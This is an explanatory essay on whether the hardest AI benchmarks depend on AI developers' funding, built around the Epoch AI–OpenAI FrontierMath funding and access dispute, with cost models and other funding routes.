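# Do the hardest AI benchmarks need AI developers' money?

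## What is in dispute

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programs to write or games to play. Developers (the companies that train the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and customers and investors use the scores to choose between models. The hardest benchmarks are expensive because builders often pay specialists to write them. Developers are among the few buyers willing to cover the cost, but they also make the models being tested. The dispute about whether builders should take this money became public in January 2025, over OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and the company's access to its problems.

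A widely used benchmark also shapes the research it measures. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have treated each lasting benchmark as a definition of progress and a roadmap for later work, and that scores distort what they were meant to track once developers optimize for them. A funder with a say in the tasks could therefore influence the direction of research as well as its own score.

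### Difficulty and saturation

A benchmark has frontier difficulty if the best current models still fail much of it. As models improve, a benchmark can lose this status within months without any change to its tasks. The term refers to difficulty for models, which may differ from difficulty for people. FrontierMath is hard for people too. Epoch AI, the research institute that built it, says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, uses the performance of untrained humans as its standard, yet every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, as The Decoder reported.

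A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. The host of Epoch AI's podcast said that benchmarks usually saturate in months, and very good ones in a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, estimates that GPQA, a set of science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. He describes it as a high-effort benchmark because many experts reviewed each question and they tried one another's questions, which confirmed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

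Effort doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will be hard, though. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, originally intended MirrorCode to be a very hard benchmark. A model has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code. Models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released.

A saturated benchmark still has some value. Burnham argues that even one that models do very well on the day it is released turns a vague impression of progress into a number. But it cannot rank the next models. Ranking them requires a harder benchmark, which costs more. The podcast's host spoke of millions of dollars. Adamczewski suspects that the benefits will grow as fast as the costs, since knowing what AI can do matters more as it grows more powerful, and Burnham thinks it reasonable to measure benchmark budgets as a percentage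 of AI companies' revenue. They may well be right about what benchmarks are worth, but that doesn't settle who should pay for them.

### How developer money reaches a builder

Developer money is payment from an AI developer to a benchmark builder through a grant, commission or contract. What the developer gets in return depends heavily on which of the three it uses.

An unrestricted grant normally gives the funder the least in return. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* (2025), the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks welcomed its first AI-lab donors, five in all. Their gift was not strictly unrestricted, because the Foundation promised to spend it on more and better games for ARC-AGI-3, the software to run them, and outreach to researchers. The labs get public credit and a benchmark to aim for. Under the testing policy in the Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*,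 sponsors get no privileged view of the hidden tasks and no influence over methods or the timing of results.

In a commission, the developer orders a benchmark and may own the problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set, which the builder withholds from the funder to test the funder's models on unseen material.

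A developer can also pay an outside evaluator a fee to test a model. Epoch AI sells model evaluations to companies and governments alongside commissioned research, and aims to charge at least what industry consultants would. The developer gets a result and some outside backing for it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists confirmation of safety claims, methodological independence and extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessments. The obvious worry is that the fee could depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on findings for evaluators who work inside a company. An evaluation fee pays for running a test, and only indirectly for writing new tasks.

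A builder can instead keep ownership of the benchmark and sell access to part of it. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a later Epoch project, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The questions are public, but Epoch sells the programs that check proposed answers. The proceeds help cover costs, chiefly payments to mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, any party may buy access, Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. In *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot version, Epoch also commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. A buyer must report any solution to Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish it.

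A pooled fund collects money from several developers and pays it out through a body that none of them controls. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* comes close. It dates from October 2023 and has drawn more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropies. It supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the dataset, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, so a company that paid in seems to get little that others could not have. However, there is now less separation between the companies and the researchers they fund. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran the fund at first, but it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own forum now manages the money directly.

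In-kind support is free model access or computing credits instead of cash. It matters because testing itself is expensive. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, caps spending on a single evaluation run at $10,000. The Foundation accepts credits from labs, discloses them, and offers no control or preferential access in return. But a developer's credits usually pay only for runs of that developer's models, so those models may still be tested more often or more thoroughly.

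AI developers also fund some academics without commissioning a benchmark. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote both *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of saturation, receives funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, as well as from public agencies and foundations.

Some would define developer money more broadly than payments from the company itself. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that routing money through a nonprofit removes the influence. Such grants are not developer money in the narrow sense, but the objection bears on whether philanthropy is an independent alternative. Benchmark builders can also have a stake in the industry through their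 own investments. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* discloses that the institute invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that developer money is necessary can mean any of the following:

1. No benchmark of frontier difficulty could exist without it.
2. None could exist at the same size and by the same date.
3. None could exist with the same reach and technical input.

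Suppose some chemists want to build a benchmark of 300 research-level problems, and each problem costs $2,000 to write and check, for a total of $600,000. A foundation offers $100,000 a year, which would pay for 50 problems a year, so the benchmark would take six years. A developer offers the full $600,000 now, and with that money the chemists could finish in one year.

Without the developer's money, there would still be a hard benchmark of 50 problems at the end of the first year, so it is false that none could exist. But nobody could have had 300 problems within the year. Those would take six years without the developer, and if models saturate problems of this kind in two, the early questions would be useless long before the chemists wrote the last ones. The story doesn't settle whether a developer's reach or technical input is needed, since this developer offered only money.

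The extra problems are useful because they make it easier to detect small differences between models. Suppose one model solves 20% of the problems and another solves 28%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.20 × 0.80/n + 0.28 × 0.72/n), where n is the number of problems. With 50 problems, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 8-point gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 300 problems, it falls to 3.5 points, and the same gap is more than twice its standard error.

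People tend to mix these claims. Epoch AI explained its agreement with OpenAI by saying that building evaluations "at this scale" takes substantial resources, that it had approached several potential funders, that OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as funding, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more impactful. These arguments concern size, technical input and reach, and none of them implies that no hard mathematics benchmark could have existed without the agreement.

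### Money without access, and access without money

Sponsor access is a funder's right to see some or all of a benchmark's problems or solutions. It often comes with funding but doesn't have to, and the two create different risks. A developer that has seen the problems could train a model on them, or on close imitations, and the score would then overstate what the model can do. A developer that has only paid cannot do this, but it may still have leverage, because a benchmark builder who hopes for another payment has a reason to keep the funder happy. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues make a related distinction in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They accept that there is a case for AI companies paying most of the cost of evaluations, since those companies gain the most from advanced models, but warn that letting them also run the evaluations creates a conflict of interest.

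Real benchmarks fall on both sides of each line.

| | Developers can see the problems | Developers have no right to see the hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers paid** | FrontierMath: OpenAI paid for the problems, owns them and can see most of the solutions | ARC-AGI-3: five labs donated, and none gets privileged access |
| **Developers did not pay** | FrontierMath: Open Problems, pilot version: a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supported it, and the questions are public | ARC-AGI-2, hidden sets: the Foundation built them before its first lab donations |

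The cells leave out differences in access. Open Problems moved up a row when OpenAI bought the checking programs, but any rival could buy them too. Access open to every company gives no single company an advantage, whereas OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath is exclusive.

"No access" also has degrees. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private tasks and another 120 "semi-private" ones. To test a commercial model, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send the semi-private tasks through the developer's servers. It requires the developer to agree to retain no data, so the secrecy of those tasks depends partly on the developer honoring that agreement. The foundation concedes that some leakage is possible over time.

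### Where the two sides part

One side holds that without AI developers' money, the hardest benchmarks would not exist or would come too late to be useful. The other holds that a sponsor's access and control spoil the benchmarks it funds. They disagree about four factual questions.

- Cost. If a modest grant can pay for a benchmark of frontier difficulty, the argument from need is weak. It gets stronger if the price runs to millions of dollars and rises with every generation of models.

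- Other funders. Governments and foundations already pay for some evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues credit government AI safety institutes with independence and access to classified information, but count the expense against them. The open question is whether such funders would pay enough, and quickly enough.

- Other sources of hard tasks. Commissioning new problems from specialists is one way to get difficulty. MirrorCode takes it from software that already exists, and ARC-AGI-3 from games. If sources like these can stand in for commissioned problems, builders need less money from anyone.

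- Credibility lost. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, refuses company funding, while other evaluators accept it with conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. How much readers actually discount a sponsored score is a separate question, and if the discount is large, a developer could pay for an excellent benchmark whose results few outsiders believe.

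## The FrontierMath agreement between Epoch AI and OpenAI

### From the pilot to the apology

FrontierMath began as a pilot funded by Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, and not by OpenAI. Epoch AI disclosed this in a footnote to its clarification of January 2025, without giving the amount. It may have been small, since Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and does not include Friedman's. An adviser to the pilot later recalled that the team was concentrating on problems at the level of the mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for school students, and that the adviser's main recommendation was to aim for research level instead.

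OpenAI commissioned the full-sized benchmark of 300 problems. Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to join the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Epoch told them to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors to prevent leaks.

Epoch released the first version of its paper on November 7, 2024, without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 scored over 25% in OpenAI's own tests when it could use a lot of computing power on each answer. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of the paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the only addition about the sponsor,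 a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

The rest came out in January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A post there complained that Epoch had not told the contributors about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. The mathematicians had signed nondisclosure agreements about the problems, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's summary of the post. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. Meyer (2025) reported the story for Fortune on January 21 in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The economist Paul Romer went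 further than most critics and wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Epoch then published its clarification, which set out most of the terms.

### What the contract gave each side

OpenAI also owned the holdout set, 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing in January 2025. OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems but not the solutions.

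Withholding only the solutions gives limited protection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model taking FrontierMath submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number. Anyone who has the correct answers can therefore grade a new model automatically, as often as they like. With only the problem statements, OpenAI could not look up the answers, but it could still study which topics came up or pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

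Epoch's early descriptions of this holdout set did not match. Besiroglu's January comment, which Meyer quotes, referred to a set "unseen" by OpenAI that let Epoch verify results independently. Glazer wrote in the same period that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used it, though Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. The later clarification agreed with Glazer on the timing and added that OpenAI would see the statements. So when OpenAI announced its 25%, nobody outside the company had checked the result on withheld answers. (Epoch later scored the released version of o3 at around 10%, with a different setup and an updated set of problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.)

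OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the material was the least formal of the terms. Besiroglu said it was verbal. Epoch left it out of its clarification, and outsiders have no text to consult, so they cannot tell whether it covered anything short of training, such as using the problems to choose between experimental models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all," and that it had downloaded the problems only long after fixing the training data. This assurance is broader than the promise Besiroglu described, but it covers only past models.

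Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. That was a valuable concession, because OpenAI could not suppress a bad result or a rival's good one. But Epoch could not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. A university group that wanted to check the answer key for mistakes would have needed permission from OpenAI, whose own models were graded with that key.

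Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public who was paying, so OpenAI controlled when readers could learn of its role. Epoch asked before the November release and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. For six weeks, readers believed FrontierMath had no ties to any developer. It is unknown whether OpenAI timed the permission to suit its launch. The sponsorship became public on the day of the record score, when few people were looking at the paper's acknowledgments.

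### What contributors could have been told

Epoch's first comment and its later statement give different impressions of why the mathematicians knew so little. Besiroglu initially said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

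Both statements can be true if the contract protected OpenAI's name but not the fact that there was a sponsor. Besiroglu supports this reading by writing in the same comment that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. Someone who read only the first statement would blame OpenAI for the contributors' ignorance, but the second shows that Epoch could have told all of them that an AI company was involved and didn't.

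In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, called it a mistake that Epoch had disclosed "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who explicitly asked. This wording suggests that Epoch named OpenAI to those who asked, which is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's comment.

The secrecy probably wasn't a necessary condition of the funding either. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with its contributors, which suggests he thought OpenAI might have agreed.

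### The search for other funders

In its clarification, Epoch's only explanation for taking a developer's money is that it partnered with OpenAI "after approaching several potential funders." This is the most direct evidence from the case on whether the money was necessary. It shows that OpenAI was not the only funder Epoch considered, but Epoch didn't name the others, say how much it had asked them for, or explain why they didn't provide the money.

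Those details would greatly change the conclusion. If five foundations had refused to fund the full amount because they thought a mathematics benchmark was a poor use of charity, the case would be good evidence that only developers will pay for one. If one of the foundations had offered enough for 100 problems, the case would show only that OpenAI's money bought a larger benchmark. It is also possible that the other candidates were AI companies, in which case the search would not be evidence about philanthropy. And Epoch may have had an acceptable offer but preferred OpenAI for its technical expertise.

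Epoch also had philanthropic funding. According to Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave it about $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, some months before the first release of FrontierMath. That money had to cover the whole institute's work, so Epoch may have had little to spare for a large commission to mathematicians. In March 2025, after the dispute, the same funder gave $70,000 specifically for improvements to FrontierMath. At least one philanthropy was therefore willing to pay something for this benchmark, though there is no sign that it would have paid for all of it. Epoch lists its work for OpenAI on the page that lists these grants but doesn't say how much OpenAI paid, so readers cannot compare the amounts.

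In the June account, Sevilla says Epoch wanted the benchmark because a challenging mathematics test would help the public see how well AI could solve new and difficult problems. Sevilla doesn't discuss the search for funders again there.

### Four complaints

People objected to the secrecy, OpenAI's access, its exclusive position compared with rival developers, and the help that a good benchmark gives a company in improving its models. Many were angry about some of these but not others.

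The secrecy drew the widest criticism. In Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), a discussion among users of the Lean proof-checking language, the mathematician Joseph Myers contrasted AI companies' habits with those of mathematics, where anyone can look up research grants in public databases and papers routinely name their funders. One commenter on LessWrong objected only to the concealment, not to Epoch taking the money or OpenAI having the solutions. The commenter argued that some contributors would have refused to take part had they known, and that Epoch had lost trust it would need later.

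Before the o3 announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told the journal Science that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI could get anywhere on the dataset. When OpenAI then announced o3's 25% score, he was annoyed and concluded that the whole affair had been a publicity stunt. Jason Rute, an AI researcher in the same thread, agreed that Buzzard had reason to feel tricked, because Epoch had made it sound as if every problem were at research level when about a quarter were at olympiad or undergraduate level.

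That quarter matters for interpreting o3's score, because a model that solved all the easiest problems and nothing else would have scored 25%. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, half of the problems were of middling difficulty and only the last quarter would take a specialist weeks. Posts by Glazer suggested that some of o3's correct answers came from outside the easiest group, but OpenAI had published no breakdown. The complaint about the missing breakdown would have been valid even if Friedman had paid for the entire benchmark.

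OpenAI's access raised the more obvious suspicion that it had trained o3 on the answers. Few of the critics believed this. *Some lessons* called it unlikely because such a good test is more useful to a company than a memorized score. Rute expected the results to mostly hold up, and asked why people who had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on public benchmarks should suddenly stop. One reason is that readers know any company could have trained on a public benchmark, so they can discount every company's score. They had thought FrontierMath was private, so they had no reason to discount OpenAI's score in particular.

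Myers thought the suspicion was natural for a different reason, namely that AI companies had a record of taking training data without permission. Others on LessWrong urged Epoch to get written confirmation of OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark. One contributor doubted this would reassure anyone, since it was unclear how an outsider could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected to OpenAI's exclusive access and told Fortune that the company should reveal how much of a competitive advantage it had received. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could run most of the benchmark's problems on its own computers, try several settings before choosing the best, and read the questions its models got wrong. Epoch could still test rival models, and according to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind later engaged it to evaluate a DeepMind system on FrontierMath.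 Epoch AI has since conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models.

The last complaint, made by a commenter on *Some lessons*, is that the arrangement would plausibly help OpenAI build better systems faster, even without cheating. Suppose that OpenAI's researchers are comparing twenty ways of training a model. They need a benchmark that is not yet saturated to tell the versions apart. If the company holds one, it can test all twenty overnight and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on a single problem. If Epoch held the benchmark and tested only finished models, the company would get one score per release. A contributor who believes that AI is advancing too quickly for safety would therefore have a reason not to write problems at all, even if the arrangement were fully disclosed.

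Another commenter replied that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems for this purpose, or hired mathematicians itself with little delay. The *Some lessons* author accepted that OpenAI might have done so, if the mathematicians were equally willing to work for it directly. Some might have refused or asked for more money than they did from a nonprofit, so the secrecy may have helped OpenAI get problems that it could not have bought as easily in its own name. The commenter's suggestion does point to a real alternative to sponsored benchmarks, which is for companies to build private tests themselves. Rute noted that Google already had two mathematics benchmarks that it showed to nobody. FrontierMath at least let the public see how different companies' models scored on the same problems.

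At least one contributor, a mathematician, weighed these points before the story broke. In a comment on *Some lessons*, the mathematician wrote that they had guessed from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, most likely OpenAI, and had thought it worse for the balance between safety and capabilities than their other research. They drafted an email withdrawing but never sent it. In hindsight they were glad they stayed, because the work was a good way to learn about something with direct impact, even if it was unclear whether that impact was good or bad.

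Hardly any of these people objected to developer money as such. One commenter on *Some lessons* saw no problem with a safety organization taking money from a lab, as long as it didn't claim otherwise. The post's writer agreed, and asked for openness about funders and access, and for a written agreement on how a sponsor may use the data. Lars Ericson, who started the Lean thread, came closest to rejecting the money. Ericson proposed that mathematicians build open benchmarks without nondisclosure agreements, and said the lack of money in it "would be the point."

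Rute supported anyone who wanted to try, but warned that unpaid benchmarks have their own faults. Rute's example was miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems that OpenAI originally built. Rute could not find anyone to translate it into Coq, another proof-checking language, and the Lean 4 version was full of mistakes. Rute wrote that some people think payment creates strange incentives, while others think it is exploitative to ask experts to work for nothing.

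### The terms of Tier 4

OpenAI had ordered more problems before Epoch published its clarification. These became Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The original 300 are Tiers 1–3. According to Scientific American, Glazer turned to the new tier after finding in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. The problem writers signed a nondisclosure agreement that allowed them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email.

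This time the problem writers could know where their work was going. Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder on the web page for the event where mathematicians met to write and judge problems, and stated that OpenAI had access to the datasets except for some held-out problems. The email precautions therefore guarded against accidental leaks, while OpenAI openly received its share of the problems under the contract.

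Epoch also withheld more from OpenAI than it had the first time. The table combines the public and private set sizes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* with the access figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the original release | 300 | 50 |
| Public examples | 10 | 2 |
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Private problems OpenAI can read | 290 | 28 |
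| Private problems for which OpenAI has solutions | 237 | 28 |
| Private problems for which only Epoch has solutions | 53 | 20 |

For Tiers 1–3, Epoch withheld the solutions to 18% of the private problems, slightly more than the 50 solutions it had promised. For Tier 4 it withholds 42%. OpenAI can read the statements of all the private problems in the older tiers, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the 20 held-out problems are hidden from it entirely, so it cannot hire someone to solve them. However, so few problems measure a model's performance less precisely than a larger set would.

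The new terms left OpenAI's exclusive position in place, because no other developer received the 28 problems. Epoch had announced the second commission in the same statement in which it apologized for the handling of the first, so the dispute changed what Epoch disclosed and withheld but did not end the partnership. (Its current rules on funding, which came later, are stricter about ownership and equal access.)

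Glazer came to doubt that keeping FrontierMath private was worthwhile. Because Epoch could not show outsiders the problems, it had to explain indirectly what models were doing, such as by publishing the problem authors' comments on a model's reasoning. Glazer wanted to look for other approaches in future projects.

The secrecy also meant that few people could look for errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a revised version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch lists an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI among its engagements for that year. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

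## The case that developers' money is needed

Epoch AI took three sentences to explain why it had accepted OpenAI's money for FrontierMath. Written out in full, the argument behind them has four premises:

1. Only experts can write tasks near the limit of what current models can do.
2. Experts' time is expensive, and useful tasks cost more of it as models improve.
3. Funders other than developers won't pay enough, or won't pay soon enough.
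4. A benchmark with a developer as its sponsor is better than no benchmark.

Epoch and its staff have defended parts of this argument. Two researchers give the most detailed account of why hard benchmarks become more expensive. They agree that experts are scarce but want governments to pay for them.

### Why the authors have to be experts

A frontier model can already answer most questions that a well-educated person could write. Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe the exceptions in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A hard question requires deep knowledge of a field, and it often depends on judgment that nobody has written down as rules, such as how an old legal doctrine applies to facts without precedent. Experts may disagree about the answer, so several of them must agree on one before the question can be used. The question must also be one that a model can't get right by merely imitating a good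 answer, so its writer has to understand how models fail. Esposito and Zhang call the people who can do all this "the evaluative 1%," although the number is a label rather than a measured figure. They think hiring thousands of less qualified writers would mostly produce more easy questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test with 2,500 public questions on academic subjects, gives some idea of how often experts fail to stump AI models. Its contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models could not answer it. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. There were about 28 attempts for each public question, though some were probably revisions of the same question.

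Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a similar struggle in May 2025, when Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a number theory problem that specialists would recognize as an open question at PhD level, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. Over the two days the group found ten problems that the model could not solve, or six days of a mathematician's time per problem.

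These cases show that even experts often fail to write a hard enough question, but not that only experts can succeed. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for instance, stumped the best models but not untrained people. The premise that experts are needed is much more plausible for benchmarks of specialist knowledge, because somebody has to know whether the answers are right.

### A model of rising costs

Esposito and Zhang turn the scarcity of experts into an argument about cost. They start with the score *s* of a model whose true quality is *q*:

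*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *ξ* is bias, such as the boost a model gets from having seen the questions in training, and *ε* is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well its items (single questions or tasks) distinguish the best models from one another. If *ε* has variance *σ*², the noise in the score has variance *σ*²/*B*², so halving the validity quadruples that variance.

Validity is a sum over all the items:

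*B* = Σ *ω*ⱼ × *φ*(*θ*ⱼ − *c*) × (1 − *z*ⱼ)

Each item *j* has a weight *ω*ⱼ, a difficulty *θ*ⱼ and an exposure *z*ⱼ between 0 and 1, which is high if the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The best models have ability *c*. The function *φ* is largest when an item's difficulty equals *c* and decreases on both sides.

A developer comparing two models learns almost nothing from an easy item that one model solves 98% of the time and the other 99%, or from a nearly impossible item that both always fail. On an item near the models' limit, one might succeed 40% of the time and the other 60%, and a few dozen items like that would start to show which model is better.

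As models improve, *c* rises and the old items lose their value, so the builder has to replace them with items close to the new limit. If *C*(*θ*) is the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty *θ*, then a useful item costs about *C*(*c*). Esposito and Zhang assume that this cost rises with difficulty at an increasing rate. For example, suppose the cost is $100 × *θ*². When the best models are at 4 on the difficulty scale, a useful item costs $1,600. At 5 it costs $2,500, an increase of $900, and at 6 it costs $3,600, a further increase of $1,100.

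Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise rather than proving it. Their proposition about replacement costs follows almost immediately from the assumed shape of *C*. If builders found a cheap source of hard items, the curve could be flat and the rest of the model would still work. Better tools could also lower the whole curve. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski guessed, somewhat reluctantly, that AI already makes benchmark development about twice as fast.

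Esposito and Zhang support the assumption with wage data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, this work paid them 15% to 25% more per hour than their main jobs, and it paid those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials 35% to 50% more. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

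Micro1 sells expert labor, so it benefits if people believe that such labor is scarce and worth a high price. Esposito and Zhang compare hard tasks with easy ones but give no trend over time, so their data can't show that a useful item becomes more expensive as models improve. The premiums are fairly small. A lawyer who makes $100 an hour at a firm would make $150 at the top of the range. If hard benchmarks are becoming several times more expensive, most of the increase must come from longer hours or more rejected attempts.

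### Why builders spend too little

Esposito and Zhang also use the model to explain why a builder left to itself would underinvest. Researchers, regulators and customers can all use a public benchmark, but the builder pays the whole cost and captures only a fraction *α* of the value. The builder therefore stops spending when the last dollar produces one dollar of benefit for itself, which is sooner than the best point for society, where the last dollar produces one dollar of benefit for everyone combined.

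For example, suppose that a benchmark's value to society in dollars is 2,000 × √*I*, where *I* is the number of dollars spent on it. One more dollar of spending then adds 1,000/√*I* dollars of value, so spending is worthwhile for society until it reaches $1,000,000, where the extra dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. A builder that captures half the value gains only 500/√*I* dollars from the extra dollar, so it stops at $250,000, a quarter of the amount that is best for society.

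A developer's money can narrow this gap. Suppose a developer would capture another 30% of the value, because it wants a reliable target for its research and a score to advertise. Together, the developer and the builder would capture 80% of the value, so it would make sense for them to spend $640,000 instead of $250,000. But a government that counted the benefits to everyone would have reason to spend the full $1,000,000.

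Underinvestment therefore justifies public money as much as developers' money, and Esposito and Zhang use it to argue for public money. They want publicly funded institutes, modeled on bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, with legal protection from the companies whose models they evaluate. They want this partly because a company has an incentive to steer a benchmark toward what its own models do well.

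### What builders have paid

Few figures have been published on what hard benchmarks cost, and they cover different things. Burnham called GPQA more expensive than usual but gave no amount.

The organizers of *Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At most 550 questions could win money, so at least 1,950 public questions earned their writers only the chance to be a co-author of the paper. *EternalMath* (2026), which describes a cheaper, automatic way to generate problems, treats the prize pool as a sign of how much human labor costs. The pool could equally be a sign of how much work academics will do for credit. It also excludes anything the organizers spent on staff, reviewers and running the models.

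METR's largest published expense comes from timing people as they complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares AI models with skilled professionals on the same tasks. The comparison uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At $50 to $100 an hour, that time would cost $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses.

The bonuses could be large. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice from around the start of 2025, offered a base rate of $100 an hour. Anyone who finished a task earned an extra $50 for each hour the task took on average, and the fastest person earned another $100 for each of those hours. If a task took eight hours on average and the fastest person needed six, that person would get $600 in base pay and $1,200 in bonuses.

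The cost of a task goes up mainly because the tasks have to get longer. Pay at METR does not seem to be rising steadily. The notice mentioned a recent increase, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, put METR's minimum at $50 an hour in April 2026. At that rate, Lee calculates, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Kwa and colleagues used successful attempts to work out how long a task takes, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in their study succeeded. At that success rate, METR would need about two attempts for every usable time, which would cost around $16,000 if the failures took as long as the successes.

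Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of the tasks models succeed at half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a benchmark's tasks must keep pace and wages stay the same, the cost of paying a programmer to attempt one task also doubles every seven months. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 12 hours, which cost $600 at METR's minimum rate. If the trend continued for two more years, the equivalent task would take about 130 hours and cost about $6,500.

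This is better evidence of rising costs than the micro1 data, because costs rise even if wages don't. However, it applies only to benchmarks that need to measure how long people take, for comparison. Money may not be enough either. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, since they might have to quit their jobs. But METR paid for the existing attempts while refusing money from AI companies, so at least one benchmark that was hard for its time did not depend on their money.

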